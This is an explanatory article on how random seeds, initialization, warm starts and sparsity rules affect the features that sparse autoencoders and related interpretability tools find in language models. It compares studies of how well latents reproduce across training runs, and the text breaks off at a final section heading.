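# Path dependence in interpretability tools: how seeds, initialization and warm starts shape the features found

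## How the tools are trained and what they can carry over from training

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes by looking at its internals as well as its outputs. Many of the tools for this are themselves small neural networks. Researchers fit them to the numbers inside a language model, then read the fitted weights as a list of things the model represents. Path dependence means that the finished tool depends on how it was trained, including its starting weights and the order of its training data. The starting weights are often random, though a few tools start from the weights of an older tool. A researcher who finds a latent (one of the tool's trained units) for, say, legal citations wants to learn something about the language model, but the latent may exist partly because of the weights the tool happened to start from. Researchers therefore need to know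 whether another equally good training run would have produced the same latent.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. In the small version of GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. A direction is a vector ignoring its length, and the standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.7, a common threshold for treating two latents as the same, is very unlikely to occur by chance.

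Most of these tools rest on the assumption that a model represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that the tools can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

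### The equations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the feature directions from a large store of activations. It rebuilds each activation from a few latents chosen out of many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

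$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the activation. Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's reading direction, and the product of that row with $x$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the result, $z_i$, is how strongly latent $i$ is active. Column $i$ of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Together, these columns form the dictionary.

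The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, is proportional to the summed strengths of all active latents, so training pushes the less useful ones to zero. (Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training.) With the L1 penalty, the decoder columns must also be held to length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $z$ any sparser. The TopK rule uses no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error.

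A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it takes the input of one of the model's layers and predicts that layer's output. Its latents therefore describe a computation, while an SAE's describe a state. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers or several models, adds up their encoder contributions into one shared list of latents, and reconstructs each source with a separate decoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats all three as one optimization problem with different choices of input and target, so most of what follows about SAEs also applies to transcoders and crosscoders.

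A linear probe is much simpler. The researcher supplies labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits one weight vector $w$ and one number $b$ so that $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ approximates the probability that the label $y$ is 1. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, averaged over the examples. Researchers choose in advance which property a probe detects, but not which features an SAE learns.

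### One training run, and where history enters

In a TopK SAE built on the recipe of Gao and colleagues, the program draws each latent's decoder direction uniformly at random before training and copies it into the encoder, so each latent starts out reading the direction it writes. The seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, determines this draw. Researchers have isolated random starting weights more cleanly than any other form of history. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. In their largest model, Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other run.

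Some starting weights come from the data instead. Gao and colleagues set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median (a kind of central point) of a sample of activations. Other recipes go further. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, describes one that picks as many random data points as there are latents, subtracts the mean $\mu$, and blends each point with a random vector $r$:

$$w = p\,(x - \mu) + (1 - p)\,r .$$

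The blended vectors become the encoder rows, and the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. Stevens reports that the AI company Anthropic suggests $p = 0.8$ for SAEs and 0.4 for one type of crosscoder, and concludes that no value suits every case. This initialization is meant to place latents where activations are dense. It also makes two runs with different seeds start near each other, which may explain some of their later agreement.

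Starting even one latent along a direction derived from the data can have a large effect that lasts through training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. On average, only 5.5% of those 50 had a counterpart in another run. When they started a single latent along the direction in which the activations vary most, and left it free to move during training, the figure rose to 68%. Reconstruction got somewhat worse, with the median unexplained share of the variance outside that direction rising from 14.9% to 16.5%.

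A run can also begin with weights copied from an earlier tool, which is called a warm start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) pooled the latents of many separately seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, initialized new SAEs with selections from the pool, and then trained them briefly. Other researchers carry a dictionary from one checkpoint of a language model to the next. In both cases the new tool starts with what the old one learned, including anything it learned by chance.

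During training, the program takes a batch of activations, computes the loss, works out the gradient (the change in each weight that would lower the loss fastest) and moves the weights a small step in that direction. Each batch acts on the weights left by the previous batches, so the order of the data can also affect the result. Barez and colleagues describe one way it could matter: once some latents have captured the common patterns, it is harder for the others to become useful. The effect of order alone is hard to measure because many experiments vary it together with the starting weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, a single seed controls both the starting weights and the choice of text samples. Changing the seed therefore changes more there than it does in Paulo and Belrose.

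### Dead latents and their revival

Some latents never become active on any input. These dead latents receive no gradient through the ordinary loss, so they stay where they are. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the starting weights. With all biases at zero, the input to latent $i$'s ReLU splits into two parts:

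$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of the activation is always around 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. The random starting weights therefore determine which latents fire before any training. How often this happens depends on the model under study. With identical SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean activation from the SAE's inputs cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. A starting bias computed from the data, like that of Gao and colleagues, also helps reduce this share. Stevens's recipe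 starts the equivalent bias at zero and learns it during training.

Most recipes try to revive dead latents during training, which adds another source of path dependence. One method is resampling, as in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). For each dead latent, the algorithm draws a random data point, subtracts the current dictionary's reconstruction of it, and scales the difference to length one. This vector becomes the latent's new decoder direction, and a copy one tenth as long becomes its encoder row. Where the latent restarts therefore depends on which point was drawn and on what the other latents had learned by then.

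The alternative is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. With AuxK and matched encoder and decoder initializations, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to text embeddings for medical search, the same kind of loss reduced the dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, averaged over three seeds. The 95% interval around the 38 was ±116, so the count still varied a good deal between seeds.

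### Why the start can outlast training

Whether the starting point still affects the result at the end of training depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For example, $(w-3)^2$ is convex, and gradient descent with small steps reaches $w = 3$ from anywhere. The loss $(w^2-1)^2 + 0.2w$ is non-convex. Its lowest point is near $w = -1.02$, but it also has a shallower valley near $w = 0.97$, where gradient descent with small steps ends up if it starts at $w = 2$.

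Both examples have exactly one best answer. A convex loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so in the convex example every run that converges ends at the same point, wherever it started. In the non-convex example, the final value of $w$ still depends on which side the run started. A convex loss can also have a flat bottom with many best answers, and then the endpoint can depend on the starting point. With $(a+b-3)^2$, for example, every pair that sums to 3 is optimal. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them never changes.

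The probe's loss is convex, and with a small penalty on the squared weights it has a single minimum. The SAE's loss is non-convex because the decoder multiplies latent strengths that depend on the encoder. Tang and colleagues show that a simplified version of this loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is held fixed. It is also convex in the encoder when the decoder is held fixed, as long as the same features keep activating the same latents. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The ideal solution gives each feature its own latent and has zero loss. But suppose latent 1 fires for both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while latent 2 never fires. The loss is then 1, but the gradient is zero for every weight, so a training run that starts there stays there.

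### Reordering is harmless

Swapping two rows of an SAE's encoder, along with their biases and the matching decoder columns, renumbers the latents but doesn't change the function the SAE computes. An SAE with $n$ latents has $n!$ such orderings, all with the same loss and the same dictionary directions. Comparing latent 5 in one run with latent 5 in another is therefore pointless. Paulo and Belrose instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity. They also point out that in ReLU networks, scaling a latent's input up and its output down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Fixing the decoder columns at length one removes this second symmetry.

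### What an interpretation score measures

Training produces latents as unlabeled directions. Researchers label thousands of them using automated interpretation. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, and a second step tests whether the description predicts where the latent is active in unseen passages. The score measures how accurate these predictions are. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not, and got an average score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

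The scores have known weaknesses. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well under an earlier method, even though it also covers many cases in which the latent does not fire. A more basic limitation for studying path dependence is that each score covers a single latent in a single run. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its best match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Although the description was accurate, a researcher who used the other seed would not have had that latent to describe.

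### What counts as an equally good run

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a run on all the data and a run on a random part of it approach the same dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, under four conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, there must be enough data for the loss to be nearly the same on both samples, training must get close to the optimum, and all optima must contain the same latents (identifiability). The same argument applies to two runs with different seeds. Because the objective is non-convex, training may not get close to the optimum, and even if it does, identifiability can fail. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, for a general dictionary, several sparse combinations can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed.

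An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents as an SAE trained on more data. On the model Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its latents passed a strict test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed.

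Different sets of latents can still lead a researcher to the same conclusion. In *SALVE* (2025), ten autoencoders with different starting weights and data shuffling each learned a distinct set of latents from the same image classifier. When the experimenters used each set to suppress the classifier's classes, the ten resulting curves were nearly identical, and the same classes were the hardest to suppress.

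## How much of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes with the random seed

Counting the latents that two runs share requires a rule for when a latent in one run is the same as a latent in the other. Studies of SAEs use different rules, which partly explains why their figures disagree.

### Matching latents across runs

Most rules compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. The simplest rule takes each latent's nearest neighbour, the latent in the other run with the highest cosine, and counts the original latent as found if that cosine is at least 0.7. Two latents in one run can share a nearest neighbour and both count as found. Researchers can prevent this by first matching latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm and then applying the threshold.

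A small example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose two runs each learn three latents. In run A, $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in a plane, 40° apart, and $a_3$ is perpendicular to that plane. In run B, $b_1$ lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$, 15° from the first and 25° from the second. The direction $b_2$ is in the same plane, 60° beyond $a_2$, and $b_3$ points the same way as $a_3$. The cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
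|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.97 | −0.17 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both matched to $b_1$, and $a_3$ is matched to $b_3$. All three cosines pass 0.7, so run A's dictionary looks fully reproduced. Under one-to-one matching, only one latent can be matched to $b_1$. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 0.97 + 0.50 + 1 = 2.47, while swapping their partners gives only 1.73. The algorithm therefore matches $a_2$ to $b_2$ at 0.50, and only two of the three latents pass. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which run comes first. If we start from run B, $b_2$'s highest cosine is 0.50, so again only two of the three latents pass.

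Some researchers skip the threshold and average the matched cosines, which gives 0.82 here. So the same pair of dictionaries can score 100%, 67% or 0.82, depending on the measure.

On real SAEs, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching have given similar results. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matching latents with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest-neighbour matching because it takes much less computation. When they repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm, they got nearly identical sets of matched latents (the overlap was 97.8% of the two sets combined). Comparing encoders as well as decoders may matter more than the matching method. Paulo and Belrose match encoder and decoder directions separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues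 compare only decoders, which is a more lenient test.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so two latents that similar may not mean the same thing. To check, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched latents across two runs, had a language model describe each latent separately, and had it rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs, below about 0.11, averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the ratings drop steeply as cosine falls.

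Some latents that fail the threshold still have a counterpart with the same meaning. In one pair with a cosine below 0.58, both latents responded to the word "yellow", and their descriptions scored 9. The cosine can also be high for latents with different meanings, for instance when the activations have a large mean and many latents point partly along it.

### From two runs to nine

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens of text. The first two runs shared 42% of their latents.

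They then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in one run were orphans in all eight comparisons with the others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in each other run, independently, the share missing from all eight would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. So the latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing in almost every run and a large group almost never reappearing. Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of single-run latents as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests, by extrapolation from nine runs, that some latents would remain unique however many seeds they tried.

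The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, also trained on a feedforward layer. These SAEs had the same ratio of latents to activation size as the SAEs for smaller models, but many more latents in total. The lower figure could therefore come from the larger model, the wider dictionary or both.

Latents that recurred in more runs had better interpretation scores on average, but many found in a single run also scored well, so the orphan latent for country names in Supreme Court citations was not the only interpretable one.

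### How often a latent reappears

A comparison of two runs gives only an average. If half the latents match, each latent might have an even chance of recurring, or half might always recur and half never. Gerasimov and colleagues tell these cases apart by estimating a reappearance probability for each latent. They take one run as the reference, compare it with $N$ others, and compute

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

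Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the reference run, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match for latent $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p_i$ is the fraction of other runs that contain a match. They call a latent stable if this fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Each run used a billion tokens. As in Paulo and Belrose's work, all runs saw the data in the same order and differed only in initialization. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 4.

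The distribution of $\hat p_i$ had two peaks and a mean of about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, clearly separate group recurred in almost none. The paper gives two slightly different breakdowns for this setting, one with 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable, and the other with 45% and 8%. That leaves 38% to 47% of latents between the two cutoffs, and these must recur in roughly 60% to 65% of runs on average for the overall mean to be 0.75.

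Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Automated descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Given 100 labelled descriptions but not the meaning of the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 new descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

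### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the stable and unstable latents each contribute. They set a random selection of latents to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and measured how far explained variance fell. They also inserted the rebuilt activations into GPT-2 at layer 7 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. They repeated each measurement with ten random selections, and also ran a version that rescaled each rebuilt activation to its original length, to rule out damage caused only by a shorter vector.

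Removing unstable latents barely changed explained variance and made next-token prediction only modestly worse, even when many were removed. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, but four times as many unstable latents were removed, so firing frequency alone doesn't explain the result. Stable latents are also more likely to be very strongly active when they fire, which probably explains some of the gap.

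This is reassuring for someone who wants a broad description of what a layer represents, since most of the reconstruction comes from latents that also appear with other seeds. It is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because both measures are averages over ordinary web text, and a latent that matters on one document in a million hardly affects them. An unstable latent with a small individual effect can also still reflect something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within a region of activation space that is common to every run.

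### Dictionary width

Several properties of an SAE affect how much of its dictionary recurs across seeds, and the number of latents has received the most attention. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings (vectors that each summarize a whole passage) from Google's gemini-embedding-2 model. At each of three widths, they retrained the SAE with a different seed, which may have changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights. The share of latents with a match in the other run was 91.8% at 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had 64 active latents per input, while the other two widths had 32, so width may not account for the whole drop.

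Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia-160M and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar data. They proved that larger SAEs recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common, if embeddings are sparse sums of those features and certain other conditions hold.

Wider dictionaries contain far more reproducible latents, but also a larger proportion that a new seed would replace. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents raised the number of matched latents from 470 to 3,564, an increase equal to 86% of the latents added. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 raised it to 17,856, an increase equal to 50% of the latents added.

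At the other extreme, very small SAEs have almost no room to differ. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted a short list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking an intermediate result. They trained SAEs with 5 to 50 latents on activations averaged over each sentence of a model's written reasoning. To test stability, they trained a 15-latent SAE on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model five times with different seeds. The runs also differed in length, from 17 to 35 passes through the data. Across all ten pairs of runs, 93.3% of latents (14 out of 15) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

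Venhoff and colleagues take this as evidence that the geometry of the activations determines their list. That explanation is plausible for a dictionary this small. But fifteen latents can capture only the broadest differences between sentences, so the result gives little evidence about whether the finer distinctions in a dictionary of thousands would also recur.

Width doesn't always reduce agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three widths on several models and layers, and the share of unstable latents moved in different directions:

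| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Quadrupling the number of latents cut the unstable share of the dictionary by more than half on layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it to almost half on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's finding that greater width reduces overlap also came from Pythia-160M, so it may not hold for every model.

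Experiments on artificial data suggest why the direction could vary. Song and colleagues generated data from a known set of features, then measured how well each SAE recovered the true features and how well the SAEs agreed with each other, both as averages of matched cosines. With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature equally well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60, because each run could represent only some of the features. Extra latents may therefore raise agreement when a dictionary is too small for its layer and lower it when the dictionary is already large enough. This is hard to check on a real model because nobody knows how many features a layer of GPT-2 has.

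### Active latents, training length, firing rate and layer

Allowing more latents to be active at once lowers agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2, where raising $k$, the number of active latents, from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8% and cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. Explained variance rose from 86.2% to 90.2% over the same range, so choosing $k$ for reconstruction alone makes the dictionary depend more on the seed. But setting $k$ too low can make SAEs worse at recovering the true features. On Song and colleagues' artificial data, which had exactly 8 features active in each example, recovery was best at $k = 8$ and worsened slowly above that value and quickly below it.

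Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from short training, so training longer reduces it. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grew with training time. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features dropped early, then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable features was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but ever more slowly. These results suggest that even longer training would leave about 8% of features unstable.

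Latents that fire often are usually more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million had a mean of 0.96. One possible reason comes from their experiments on artificial data, where the more common groups of features took up a disproportionate share of the dictionary, leaving too few latents to cover the rare ones.

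In Paulo and Belrose's data, the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine runs, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. Between these extremes, however, many orphans fired more often than latents common to all runs. A high firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent would appear again with a different seed.

Seed dependence also varies by layer, in ways that differ by model, so a figure measured at one site in one model is a poor guide to another. In GPT-2, the unstable share of the 16,384-latent SAEs fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. They also found that latents from SAEs trained on feedforward outputs overlapped more across seeds than those from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total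 that each layer adds to, in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

### TopK against L1

Before Paulo and Belrose's paper, SAEs looked much more reproducible. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its GPT-2 training runs at layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust to a change of seed, even though the seed changed both the starting weights and the text samples. Paulo and Belrose cite it as one of two earlier works in which more than 90% of GPT-2 latents recurred. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

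To see whether the sparsity rule was responsible, Paulo and Belrose trained several types of SAE on GPT-2. The types with an L1 penalty had more overlap between seeds than TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the initialization. All the SAEs in their comparison had 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
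|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token separately. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

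The L1 SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructed less well. With about 60 active latents, it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, against 10.8% for TopK. Poorer reconstruction does not fully explain its stability, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents had almost the same explained variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and still had about a ninth as many unstable latents. However, it was less sparse, needing nearly three times as many active latents to reconstruct as well. On these numbers, JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise, with about a third of TopK's unstable share and less than a percentage point of explained variance lost.

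Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE, changing only the initialization between runs, and scored each type by the average cosine over all matched pairs. TopK scored 0.82 and the L1 type 0.47 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M; on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.79 and 0.57. As the three-latent example shows, the TopK score on Pythia doesn't mean that 82% of latents were shared. However, 83% of the matched pairs in one comparison had a cosine above 0.58. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement on the same model, 42%, but they used a dictionary twice as wide, a different layer and a stricter rule.

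To explain their ranking, Gerasimov and colleagues point out that TopK and BatchTopK behave almost identically, and infer that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence. Under TopK, any two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with $k$ latents are equally good, but an L1 penalty also favours lower total activity, so fewer dictionaries are tied for best.

Song and colleagues argue from a theorem that an SAE's dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents, if the SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with $k$ latents at a time and the data covers every combination of $k$ latents. They reason that TopK training pushes towards these conditions. On small artificial datasets, TopK recovered the true features better than L1, scoring 0.97 against 0.63. SAEs on language models are far from meeting the conditions, though. The TopK SAEs in the table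 above leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained, and no dataset could contain every combination of 64 latents out of 16,384.

Neither argument explains why the measurements conflict. Dead latents probably account for a good part of the conflict. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, including dead latents, and even the closest match for a dead latent in another run is usually poor. If 40% of a dictionary were dead, with cosines near zero, and the rest averaged 0.8, the overall score would be about 0.48. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many more dead or nearly dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the score. The L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues must have had almost no dead latents, because only 0.3% to 0.6% of their latents counted as unstable, and a dead latent stuck near its random starting direction would almost always count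 as unstable. They may have had so few because they were trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

The JumpReLU results give some support to this reading. JumpReLU scored only 0.49 on Pythia-160M, where Song and colleagues found many dead latents, and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B. Such a large difference within one type of SAE suggests that the scores depend as much on how well training went as on the sparsity rule.

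Two other differences could matter. Both studies that favour L1 used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. Song and colleagues also picked, for each type of SAE, the setting with the highest agreement between runs. On Pythia, the selected L1 penalty was the strongest they tried, so the best value may lie outside their range. The limited range can't be the full explanation, because on Gemma the selected penalty was in the middle of the range and L1 still had much lower agreement. A direct test would apply both measures to the same SAEs and leave out the dead latents.

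## Why training does not settle on a single dictionary

Some disagreement between seeds remains even after very long training. Each seed may lead training to a different solution, all of them worse than the best one, or several dictionaries may fit the data equally well. The two earlier example losses show the difference. A better optimizer would avoid the shallower valley of $(w^2-1)^2+0.2w$, but no optimizer can improve on any of the tied answers to $(a+b-3)^2$.

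Better training might eventually produce the same dictionary every time if runs differ only because they get stuck in poor optima. But if several dictionaries meet the training objective equally well, the model may have no single correct list of latents to find.

### Telling poor optima from ties

If runs with different seeds stop at solutions of unequal quality, their final losses should differ, the runs with the lowest losses should agree most, and better optimization should make all the runs more similar. If the solutions are equally good, the losses should be equal and better optimization should do little to increase agreement. Equal losses alone can't distinguish the two cases, though. With thousands of latents, one run may do slightly better on some and slightly worse on others, so very different local optima can have almost the same total loss.

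Ordinary training seems to stop short of the best solution. Tang and colleagues prove that poor stopping points are common. One exists whenever an encoder can divide the true features into groups and give each group one latent, with at least one group containing several features. At such a point the loss is positive, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower it. Changing both together might, so a real run need not get stuck there. But in an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, resampling dead latents lowered the final loss, so the standard run had not found the best solution.

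Data with a known answer allow a cleaner test. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs on them with different seeds. The coefficients could be negative, which an ordinary latent can't represent. One variant therefore allowed negative latent strengths. Another also used an encoder that refines its estimate over five steps, along with a penalty that keeps latents that are active together distinct. Agreement is the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign:

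| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic | Signed latents | 0.318 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic | Signed latents, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed latents, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, the runs agreed almost perfectly once the error was close to zero. The data determined a single dictionary, which the standard SAE failed to find. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method solves for each activation's latent strengths separately instead of predicting them with a linear encoder, and recovered known dictionaries almost perfectly in settings where existing methods did worse.

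On Pythia-160M, the SAE with the lowest error agreed slightly less across seeds than the standard SAE. The paper attributes this to optimization, because the five-step encoder is clearly flexible enough to reconstruct well. But ties between dictionaries would produce the same pattern, since lowering the error doesn't make seeds agree if several dictionaries can reach the lower error. The synthetic data had no ties built in, so it can't be used to estimate how common ties are in a language model.

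Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces the non-convexity to the limited number of latents. The analysis uses an idealized L1 problem in which latent strengths can take any non-negative value. With $N$ activations and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, the problem has a convex form in which every local minimum is global. For a billion activations, this threshold is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ latents. The resulting dictionary would also be useless as a list of features, because it would give a separate latent to every direction in which an activation points.

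### A tie worked through

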